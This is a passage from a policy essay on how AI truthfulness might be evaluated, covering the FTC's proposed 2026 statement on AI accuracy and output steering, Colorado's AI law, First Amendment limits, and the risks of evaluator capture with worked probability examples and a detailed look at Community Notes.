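The purchasing rule affects only what the government buys. On the day Vought issued his memorandum, Trump signed a second order, number 14365, which could affect every chatbot sold to the public. It gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, 90 days to explain when that law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

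The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026 it released a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which its two members had approved unanimously (FTC, 2026). The public could comment until 31 July. The commission had not adopted a final version or given a date for one when PYMNTS published *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*.

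The commission argues that AI companies advertise their systems as accurate and that consumers believe them. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) notes that the commission's statement cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The commission also cites a figure that consumers accept more than 90 percent of answers without checking. It concludes that a company that secretly trains its model to pursue some other aim misleads consumers about something they care about, which is deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act whatever the company's motive.

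The commission gives the example of a company that trains a model to correct what its developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. Its rule doesn't cover ordinary hallucinations, which makes it almost the opposite of the rule against negligent falsehoods. Gemini's wrong ballot deadline would probably break the negligence rule but not the commission's, unless someone had caused the mistake deliberately.

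The statement also concerns what companies claim about their chatbots, not the chatbots' output. Moriarty (2026) points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that a company could lawfully sell a "woke" chatbot as long as it didn't suggest the chatbot was neutral. Moriarty, a lawyer who advised the commission's previous chair, thinks the legal theory is much milder than the political language around it.

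In its proposed policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission presumes that every general chatbot comes with an implied promise of accuracy, which a company can withdraw only by being very clear about it. According to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026), a line in the terms of service is not enough, and a warning that later disappears into fine print probably isn't either. The further the chatbot departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the warning has to be. Undisclosed attempts to avoid controversial topics can also count as steering, as when a company's chatbot stops discussing the 2020 election without telling users.

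The commission would probably struggle to tell deliberate steering from honest error. PYMNTS notes that it has no test for this, and that chatbots give different answers to the same question anyway. The best evidence would be in the developer's training records and instructions. An investigator could demand those, but the demand would be expensive to answer and might leak. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that any perceived bias could prompt an inquiry, including into businesses that only adapt another company's model. The commission might therefore be able to discourage certain answers through investigations alone, without bringing a case.

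Courts may not accept the theory. Moriarty cites a case about the tractor maker International Harvester, in which the commission itself declined to treat pure silence about a product's safety as deception, because doing so would leave the concept of deception with almost no limits. ICLE, a law-and-economics research centre, reviewed the main AI companies' actual promises and concluded that the commission may have no viable basis for enforcement. A policy statement is also normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency can give, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

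### Colorado and the meaning of accuracy

Trump's second order singled out one state law, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required measures against discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued to block the act in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit. A federal court temporarily stopped Colorado from enforcing it, and the state's legislature replaced it in May, PPC Land reports. The new version takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The commission believes the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

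National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026) gives the most persuasive version of the commission's reasoning. If a developer is liable when its customers use its system in a discriminatory way, it has an incentive to put equal outcomes ahead of accuracy and little reason to tell anyone. Customers who paid for the most accurate predictions would then get less accurate ones.

In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, disputes the premise that correcting a system's bias makes it ideological or less accurate.

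Either side could be right about a particular system. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30 out of 100 applicants from one group and 20 out of 100 from another, and its developer adjusts it to recommend 25 from each. If the original scores predicted job performance equally well for both groups, the adjustment made the tool less accurate, and employers would want to know. But if the tool had learned from appraisals by managers who underrated the second group, the adjustment may have made it more accurate. An evaluator could check by comparing the scores with how well people later did their jobs. Neither the commission's proposal nor the phrase "truthful outputs" in Trump's order requires anyone to make this comparison.

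Even if the commission is right about accuracy, it has a weak claim to override the state. A federal law can displace a state law without saying so if nobody can obey both, but here a company can, by adjusting its system and telling its customers. The remaining argument is that the state law obstructs Congress's aims. Moriarty reports that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called this approach "an incoherent doctrine" when he was a lawyer for Virginia. The proposal states only that federal law displaces state law "to the extent it conflicts", which hardly anyone would deny.

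In practice, a policy meant to free AI companies from state rules may have little effect on those rules while giving federal officials a new reason to investigate the companies. Ferguson's successors could use that reason too. Moriarty suggests that, by the same logic, a future commission could sue a company whose chatbot secretly favoured advertisers' products.

### Disputes over who may evaluate

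Both parties have accused the other of using evaluators to control speech, and each has had some reason to.

In April 2022, under President Biden, the Department of Homeland Security announced a Disinformation Governance Board. It said the board would coordinate the department's work against false information from foreign states and people smugglers, and would have no power over what Americans said. Republicans called the board a Ministry of Truth. The department had made that comparison easy by not explaining clearly what the board would do. It suspended the board after three weeks and abolished it that August. The episode suggests that a public evaluator can fail before it makes any rulings if the public doesn't know the limits of its powers.

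A more serious complaint was about pressure applied in private. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued over messages in which Biden administration officials had urged platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected the claim by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. The majority didn't decide whether the officials had gone too far, but the three dissenting justices thought they had.

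Republican officials have since pressured AI companies too. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had reportedly ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that the answers might be deceptive under state consumer law. Such a ranking is an opinion, so an evaluator of truthfulness could check only the facts offered to support it. In *Murthy*, Missouri had objected to officials pressuring private companies over lawful speech, and Bailey's letters did something very similar.

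In 2025 the FTC also demanded documents from NewsGuard, which rates news sites, as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. It then allowed two large advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, to merge on conditions that restrict their use of such ratings to steer clients' advertising. Ferguson's best argument is that if a few agencies all rely on the same ratings, a low score can cut off a publisher's income, and competition law has long covered collective boycotts. NewsGuard replied that it rates sites by published criteria and gives high scores to many conservative ones. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the FTC, accusing it of punishing the company for its opinions.

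If the commission is worried about market power, it can act against coordination between advertisers without asking whether a rating is fair. Its interest in NewsGuard's judgments is harder to explain as a concern about market power. Other evaluators have probably noticed that NewsGuard now has to pay lawyers to defend its judgments about which news sites are reliable.

Foreign staff also risk being refused visas or barred from the country. In December 2025 the State Department told its consulates to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in fact-checking or content moderation, and to refuse those who had taken part in censoring Americans. Later that month it barred five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had overseen the union's rules for online platforms. The other four worked for groups that track disinformation or online hate. One of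 those four, Imran Ahmed, was a legal resident of the United States, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

The department holds that people who help foreign governments suppress American speech have no right to a visa. That is at least arguable for an official who threatened American platforms with penalties, but much less convincing for a fact-checker, who publishes an opinion that anyone can ignore. An American evaluator that wants to hire specialists in Kiswahili or Ukrainian politics would now have to warn them that the job could be held against them when they try to enter the country.

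### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment protects private speakers from the government, but how much depends on whether the government is buying from them, regulating them or pressuring them.

A government has the most freedom to set rules for AI systems when it is the buyer. It can choose what its own chatbot tells the public, just as it can choose what to print in a leaflet. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the federal government to fund family-planning advice on condition that the funded projects didn't promote abortion. But in 2013 the court ruled that the government couldn't require American health charities to adopt an official policy against prostitution in return for grants, because this controlled what they said outside the funded work. A federal agency can therefore probably insist on a neutral chatbot for its own staff, but it probably couldn't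 require the vendor to change the version it sells to everyone else. The vendor may make that change anyway, because training one model is cheaper than training two.

Regulation faces stricter limits. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection merely because it is false. Misleading advertising isn't protected, which is why the FTC's theory depends on what companies promise. The agency would have a strong case against a company that advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly instructing it to favour one party.

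The commission's position is weaker when it has to decide which answers are accurate. The EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the proposal makes the commission a judge of accuracy and that its judgments would depend on viewpoint. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) urges the agency to return to its core work of protecting consumers. Disputes over accuracy can already involve federal agencies. The CDC's website now disputes the claim that vaccines don't cause autism, so a developer that trained its chatbot to follow paediatricians instead might have to prove that it wasn't steering the chatbot's answers.

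The EFF also calls the proposal a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. That seems exaggerated, since the commission would sue afterwards and the statement itself forbids nothing. The EFF's objection to the warnings is stronger. A company that believed its chatbot was accurate, but expected the commission to disagree, could protect itself only by telling users that the chatbot wasn't designed to give the best answer.

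How far a chatbot's answers count as speech is also unsettled. The ACLU (2026) told the commission that some uses of AI models involve protected speech or editorial choices and others don't. An essay about a president is much closer to protected speech than a score used to decide who gets a loan. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court stated that a government may not force private platforms to change their mix of views just to make it better balanced. If that reasoning extends to chatbots, a law requiring all of them to be politically neutral would probably fail, even if they do lean left.

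Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it to get speech suppressed. The Supreme Court confirmed this unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York regulator accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. The rule would apply equally to a Democratic official who wanted posts about vaccines removed and a Republican official who wanted a better ranking for Trump.

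The difficulty is finding somebody who can enforce it. After *Murthy*, a person who sues has to trace a particular injury to a particular official's actions. NewsGuard can try, because the commission addressed its demands to NewsGuard by name. A voter whose chatbot has become vaguer about the 2020 election would have to show that an official caused the change, which she almost certainly couldn't do. The developer knows why it made the change, but it may stay silent to keep its federal contracts.

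## Safeguards against capture and how well they work

### Limiting what an evaluator can punish

An evaluator that can punish only flagrant falsehoods is harder to abuse. Suppose it scores each claim's accuracy from 0 to 1 and may penalise only claims below 0.1. A captured evaluator would have to understate the score by more than 0.85 to suppress a true report of a minister's bribe that deserves 0.95, and anyone who looked at the evidence would probably notice. If the threshold were 0.5, the evaluator could suppress a reasonable claim that deserves 0.55 by scoring it slightly too low, and few people could prove bad faith.

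This limit doesn't prevent leniency, and it also fails when the evaluator is confidently wrong. When Evans and colleagues presented their paper on an online forum, one reader pointed out that during the pandemic, social media platforms had suppressed or labelled statements that contradicted health authorities, who were often mistaken. A chatbot that disagreed with those authorities could have looked flagrantly wrong.

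The caveat rule gives some protection. Under the rule Evans and colleagues describe, a chatbot could even say that the evaluator would probably call its next statement false, and that it was making the statement so that people could reassess the matter. Users would then learn that somebody disputes the ruling. The reader on the forum objected that people often disagree about whether a claim is controversial. Partisans may see the other side's view as bad faith or hate speech and reject it even with a caveat. A right to dissent also helps only if developers use it, and those that sell to the government may not.

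Evans and colleagues also want rulings to rest on evidence rather than on earlier rulings, so that a slanted verdict doesn't stand just because it was issued before. One way to do this would be to let every ruling lapse after two years unless a panel reviewed the evidence again. That would add a lot of work, because by the third year the panel would have as many old cases to review as new ones. A second review also wouldn't help if a government had changed the evidence, as happened with the CDC's page on autism.

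It is hard to enforce rules that cover AI systems but exempt human speech. Evans and colleagues foresee AI systems posing as people online to escape the stricter standard, and a campaign volunteer could post a chatbot's text under her own name. A government could prevent this by making everyone prove who they are before posting, but that would extend the controls to people. Evans and colleagues suggest the milder approach of making certificates hard to fake, so that users would know when they were talking to a certified system and could treat everything else with ordinary caution.

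### Several evaluators instead of one

Evans and colleagues speculate that several evaluators would be more robust than one, at least while the institutions are new. But more evaluators means more chances to capture one of them. How much that matters depends on how the evaluators' verdicts are combined.

Suppose there are five evaluators, and each has a 20 percent chance of being captured, independently of the others. All five escape with probability 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so there is a 67 percent chance that at least one is captured. The chance that a majority is captured is much lower:

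10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five evaluators are captured. The table shows how this affects a chatbot awaiting release, if the captured evaluators all serve the same interest and the others judge correctly.

| Who decides | Chance that captors can block a truthful chatbot | Chance that captors can approve a slanted one |
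|---|---|---|
| A single evaluator | 20% | 20% |
| Five, and any of them can veto | 67% | 0.03% |
| Five, and one approval is enough | 0.03% | 67% |
| Five, by majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Giving each evaluator a veto makes propaganda very difficult but censorship easy, and requiring only one approval does the opposite. Majority rule protects fairly well against both, and better still if the captors are rivals. If each of two parties has a 10 percent chance of capturing any given evaluator, the chance that a particular party controls a majority is only 0.9 percent.

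All this assumes that most evaluators are not captured. Another forum reader thought that almost all evaluation bodies are already captured to some degree. If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of being captured, a majority would be captured 84 percent of the time, and a single evaluator would be safer. The reader still favoured having several, because that raises the chance that at least one is honest (to 83 percent in this example). But the public would need a way to tell which one was honest.

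Evaluators with the same funder aren't independent. Suppose each evaluator's risk is still 20 percent, but half of it comes from a common funder whose capture would compromise all five. The chance of a captured majority then rises from 5.8 to 11 percent. If all the risk comes from the funder, the chance is 20 percent, and the four extra evaluators add no protection. Paying evaluators from a central fund protects them from the companies they test, but it gives whoever controls the fund some influence over every evaluator.

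Shared sources cause the same problem. Five evaluators that relied on the CDC's page about vaccines and autism would have changed their verdicts together, even if nobody had pressured them. The same could happen if they shared an automated judge. A system of several evaluators should therefore require them to disclose their funders, main sources and judges, so that outsiders can see how many independent opinions there are.

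### Wikipedia and prediction markets

Evans and colleagues suggest decentralised evaluation as an alternative, since it is harder to capture a system that relies on many scattered people who are difficult to identify. Wikipedia is the best-known example. Volunteers write the articles, cite published sources and argue over disputed wording, and the site keeps a public record of nearly every change. Volunteers could judge a public list of chatbots' claims in much the same way.

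Governments have attacked the features that protect Wikipedia. Turkey blocked the site from 2017 to 2020 over articles about its alleged links to militants in Syria. In 2024 a court in Delhi ordered the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, to disclose details of editors whom the news agency ANI had sued over the article about it. In August 2025 two Republicans in the US House of Representatives began an inquiry into organised attempts to slant articles and asked the foundation for information that could identify certain editors. Organised slanting is a real problem, but volunteers who expect the authorities to learn their names may avoid political articles.

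The forum reader who considered most evaluation bodies captured called Wikipedia the exception, but thought biased groups had partly captured it too. The reader gave no measurements. The reply posted under the paper was that people tend to argue about individual mistakes when they should compare an institution's whole record with the alternatives.

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If the price is 30 cents, traders probably put the chance at around 30 percent, and an evaluator could compare a chatbot's forecast with that estimate. Manipulating a busy market is expensive because other traders can profit by pushing the price back toward what the evidence supports, but manipulating a market with little money in it may be quite cheap.

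Prediction markets work best on questions that soon get a definite answer, such as who will win a Senate seat. They can't settle why two groups have different incomes, because no event would decide the bet. Somebody also has to declare the result. A market on inflation would probably pay out according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, so anyone who controlled the bureau would also control which bets paid out.

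### How Community Notes looks for agreement

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the largest fact-checking system run by its users. They write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to the public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, describe the model at its core:

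predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who rate most notes as helpful. The viewpoints are positions on a line, which the system infers from the ratings alone, with no data on anyone's politics. If a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, the product of their viewpoints is positive and the model predicts a higher rating. The note term is the helpfulness that viewpoints and rater leniency don't explain. X displays a note if this term is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), although the full system has further checks.

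Suppose the overall mean is 0.5, the raters are neither lenient nor strict, and their viewpoints are all either +1 or −1. The model would treat three notes roughly like this:

| Ratings | Note term | Note's viewpoint | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups find it helpful | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| The +1 group finds it helpful, the −1 group doesn't | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| The +1 group finds it helpful, nobody else rates it | 0.08 | 0.42 | No |

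The third note shows why one side can't win just by submitting more ratings. Its ratings are 0.5 above the mean, which could be explained by either the note term, which represents helpfulness, or the viewpoints. The model penalises large values of both, but it penalises a large note term five times as heavily (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026, *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*). It therefore attributes five times as much of the 0.5 to viewpoint as to helpfulness. Another thousand ratings from the same group wouldn't change that split.

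To get round this, a party would need accounts that the model places on the other side, which it could get by having them vote with its opponents for a while. Andreou and Sirivianos cite a 2025 simulation by Truong and colleagues in which small coordinated groups could manipulate which notes appeared.

The model also assumes that all disagreement fits on one line. Andreou and Sirivianos reanalysed 212.9 million ratings and found a second line, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. Still, a note about vaccines may have to win over people who distrust health agencies as well as people in both parties.

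### What Community Notes shows and what it misses

Published Community Notes seem to be accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites one study in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46 percent once a post had a note. The first figure covers only one subject, and raters judge helpfulness, which isn't the same as truth, but it suggests that requiring agreement among raters keeps out most bad notes.

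It also keeps out most other notes. X published 10.85 percent of the notes that Andreou and Sirivianos analysed. The rate was 27.2 percent for notes about scams and 7.4 percent for notes about elections. In Chuai and colleagues' data, which run to mid-2024, 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared, and notes on political and health posts were more likely to. Once a note was visible, raters with views similar to its author's gave it more support and those with opposing views gave it more negative ratings.

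Delay reduces the benefit further. For posts about health, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that the first note typically took six to seven hours to arrive, and a verdict on a note took about as long again. A note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, but one attached after 48 hours cuts them by less than 10 percent, according to research cited in Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues' *Auditing the Auditors* (2026). AI can speed up the writing, but the notes still have to wait for ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that raters on the left, right and centre all rated AI-written notes as more helpful than human ones.

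After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had gained 21,870 votes, more than either main rival, but an automated news feed had updated his total a minute after the others. A federal prosecutor in the Trump administration called the claim false. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) reports that people and AI systems wrote more than 50 notes correcting the claim, that none appeared, and that a lack of ratings was not the reason. One post making the claim got 4.6 million views.

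Community Notes in effect gives each side a veto over corrections, which protects both from unfair notes but also lets either protect a falsehood it likes. In October 2026 NewsGuard checked 189 posts containing false claims about the midterm elections and found notes on only 13, or 6.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). NewsGuard sells a rival kind of rating, but another comparison gives almost the same figure. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked Grok to check and found notes on 7.0 percent of those that Grok judged inaccurate.

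Community Notes also depends on the professional fact-checkers it is meant to replace. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) points out that contributors often cite them. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in 2025 and began testing its own notes in 16 Latin American countries in September 2026, as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there too. If fact-checkers lose the income from Meta's programme and close, the volunteers will have fewer checks to cite.

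A similar system for chatbots would face a further difficulty, because most chatbot answers are private and differ between users. Volunteers could rate answers to a public list of questions, or answers that users chose to share. Judging by X's record, the volunteers would correct scams fairly well but election falsehoods badly.

### Testing the evaluator for slant

Critics can test an evaluator with pairs of claims that differ only in which party they concern. The forum reader who raised the pandemic example also compared two real ratings by PolitiFact. It gave a rating of false to Donald Trump's claim that there were "no guns whatsoever" at the Capitol riot, and half true to Joe Biden's claim that vaccinated people "cannot spread" the coronavirus. The reader thought PolitiFact had taken Trump literally and Biden loosely.

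A reply under the paper argued that Trump's claim deserved a slightly heavier penalty because "whatsoever" signals that it is meant literally. The counterargument was that "cannot" is stronger because it means transmission is impossible. Real statements make poor pairs because the wording differs as well as the speaker.

To check an evaluator for partisan slant, a tester could write 200 claims about fictional mayors, with evidence for each, and make a second copy of every claim that changes only the mayor's party. Suppose the evaluator gives the two copies different verdicts in 40 cases. If it has no slant, about 20 of these should favour each party, and the chance that 28 or more favour the same one is below 2 percent. The tester would have to mix the claims into the evaluator's ordinary work so that the evaluator doesn't recognise the test. The test wouldn't reveal slant in the evaluator's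 choice of subjects.

Panels of opposed experts counter political slant directly. Each side could nominate three people, and a claim would count as false only if at least two from each side agreed. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which a small, politically balanced crowd matched professional fact-checkers on contested political news. But participants in an experiment have little to lose. The forum reader mentioned that the research group Ought had found it very difficult to design debates that bring out the truth when the debaters don't care about it. Party nominees might behave like those debaters, and the panel would then deadlock as the raters did in Los Angeles. Publishing each expert's vote and reasons would help, because an expert who denied an official election count would have to do so under her own name.

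If an evaluator publishes its questions and grades, anyone can repeat its work. X publishes the code and data behind Community Notes, and *Request a Note* (2025) used the code to reproduce 99.7 percent of the notes' statuses. Few other evaluators are this easy to check. But X can reduce what it releases. Andreou and Sirivianos found that the June 2026 file they had used was no longer available a few weeks later, and that the public release had shrunk. A law or contract should therefore require an evaluator to publish, and an independent archive should keep copies. The evaluator could publish its test questions after replacing them.

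In hidden re-grading, a second team judges a random sample of claims without seeing the original verdicts. The pollution audits in Gujarat suggest that this works when both teams measure the same physical quantity, such as emissions from a chimney. Rewarding evaluators for matching the second team is riskier when claims are contested, because they may learn to guess the popular answer.

A scoring rule on X may have pushed raters to agree with the majority. In September 2022 Community Notes began scoring raters by how often they agreed with a note's final status, and the score determined whether they could write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters on the minority side then moved towards the majority, and that the minority's share of all raters fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent. Elon Musk bought the company that October and the programme soon expanded, so the new rule may not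 explain the whole change. But early users shifted more than newcomers, which fits the researchers' explanation that the rule played a part. The researchers propose giving more weight to consistent raters, even those who consistently disagree with the majority.

Comparing evaluators with each other takes little work, because it uses verdicts that already exist. *Fact-check?* found that 1.6 percent of the posts Grok judged accurate carried a note, compared with 7.0 percent of those it judged inaccurate. This is mildly reassuring about both Grok and the notes, but they aren't fully independent, since Grok and X belong to the same group of companies and may draw on the same news coverage. Agreement between evaluators with different owners and sources would be more reassuring. When evaluators disagree, the comparison can't show which of them is wrong, but it can help a human checker decide which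 verdicts to examine.

### The "Ministries of Truth" objection

One reader of the 2021 paper feared that its proposals could backfire. The reader argued that chatbots, if left alone, would say whatever kept people's attention, and people would learn not to trust them. If politicians and chief executives followed the paper's advice, they might set up prestigious "Ministries of Truth" that trained chatbots to stick to a party line. These chatbots would be no more truthful, but people would trust them more because they had certificates from "the right Ministries".

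In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question session, Cotton-Barratt and Evans (2021) accepted that this could happen and would be harmful. But they were sceptical of leaving a problem unsolved for fear that a solution would make people complacent. They also doubted that people would distrust chatbots by default. They thought companies would make chatbots fairly truthful on ordinary subjects, because one that constantly stated blatant falsehoods wouldn't be useful, and that some people would believe a chatbot because it wrote well, just as human charlatans keep devoted followers. They expected some regulation anyway and wanted better research to be available when it came. The questioner eventually broadly endorsed their work, but doubted that the regulation it inspired would differ much from what would have happened without it.

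Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much a certificate raises trust and how likely capture is. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Users believe 40 percent of its claims without a certificate and 90 percent with one. An honest evaluator cuts the false claims to 20, while a captured one leaves all 100. Users hold 40 false beliefs with no evaluator, 18 with an honest one and 90 with a captured one. The table uses the earlier chances of capture, 20 percent for one evaluator and 5.8 percent for a majority of five. The last column double-counts false beliefs under a captured evaluator, because its captors would choose falsehoods that do more damage.

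| | Expected false beliefs | Counting those under capture twice |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator | 40 | 40 |
| One evaluator | 32 | 50 |
| Five evaluators, by majority | 22 | 27 |

With these numbers, the reader's fear is justified if there is a single evaluator and its captors choose damaging falsehoods, but not if there are five independent evaluators. The calculation leaves out a benefit of certificates, which is that people would come to believe more true claims.

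The objection also assumes that people distrust uncertified chatbots, which seems doubtful given the FTC's figure on how rarely consumers check what chatbots tell them. If users already believe 90 percent of what an uncertified chatbot says, they end up with 90 false beliefs without an evaluator, and fewer even with the single evaluator. But if people are more suspicious of political claims, the danger is greater for those claims, because a certificate could do more to change people's minds.

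### Having no evaluator at all

Having no evaluator would avoid both the risk of its capture and the cost of testing. Companies would compete to sell truthful chatbots, customers would leave those that misled them, and the courts would deal with fraud and defamation. People could compare several chatbots and make up their own minds.

Evans and colleagues think competition would help but would supply too little truthfulness. Customers can't reward truthfulness if they can't detect it. A truthful chatbot also benefits people other than its customers by making information more trustworthy in general, and its developer can't charge for that. Rivals can copy research on making systems truthful, which weakens the incentive to fund it. Evans and colleagues compare this to corruption, which remains common in many countries even though most customers would rather deal with honest firms.

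Politics can influence chatbots' answers even without an evaluator. Officials can pressure developers directly, as Missouri's attorney general did, and developers can change a chatbot's instructions without telling anyone. If an evaluator has to publish its verdicts and evidence, outsiders can at least check them, but an evaluator that works in secret would probably be worse than having none.

The case for not testing AI systems is strongest for contested political claims, because honest judges disagree about them and political interests have the most to gain from controlling the verdict. An evaluator could leave out such claims and still check voting deadlines, quotations and published figures. However, someone would have to decide which claims counted as contested, and a party could try to protect a falsehood by creating enough public dispute about it, as happened with the vote count in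 Los Angeles. The exemption would therefore have to apply only where the evidence is divided, regardless of how divided the public is.
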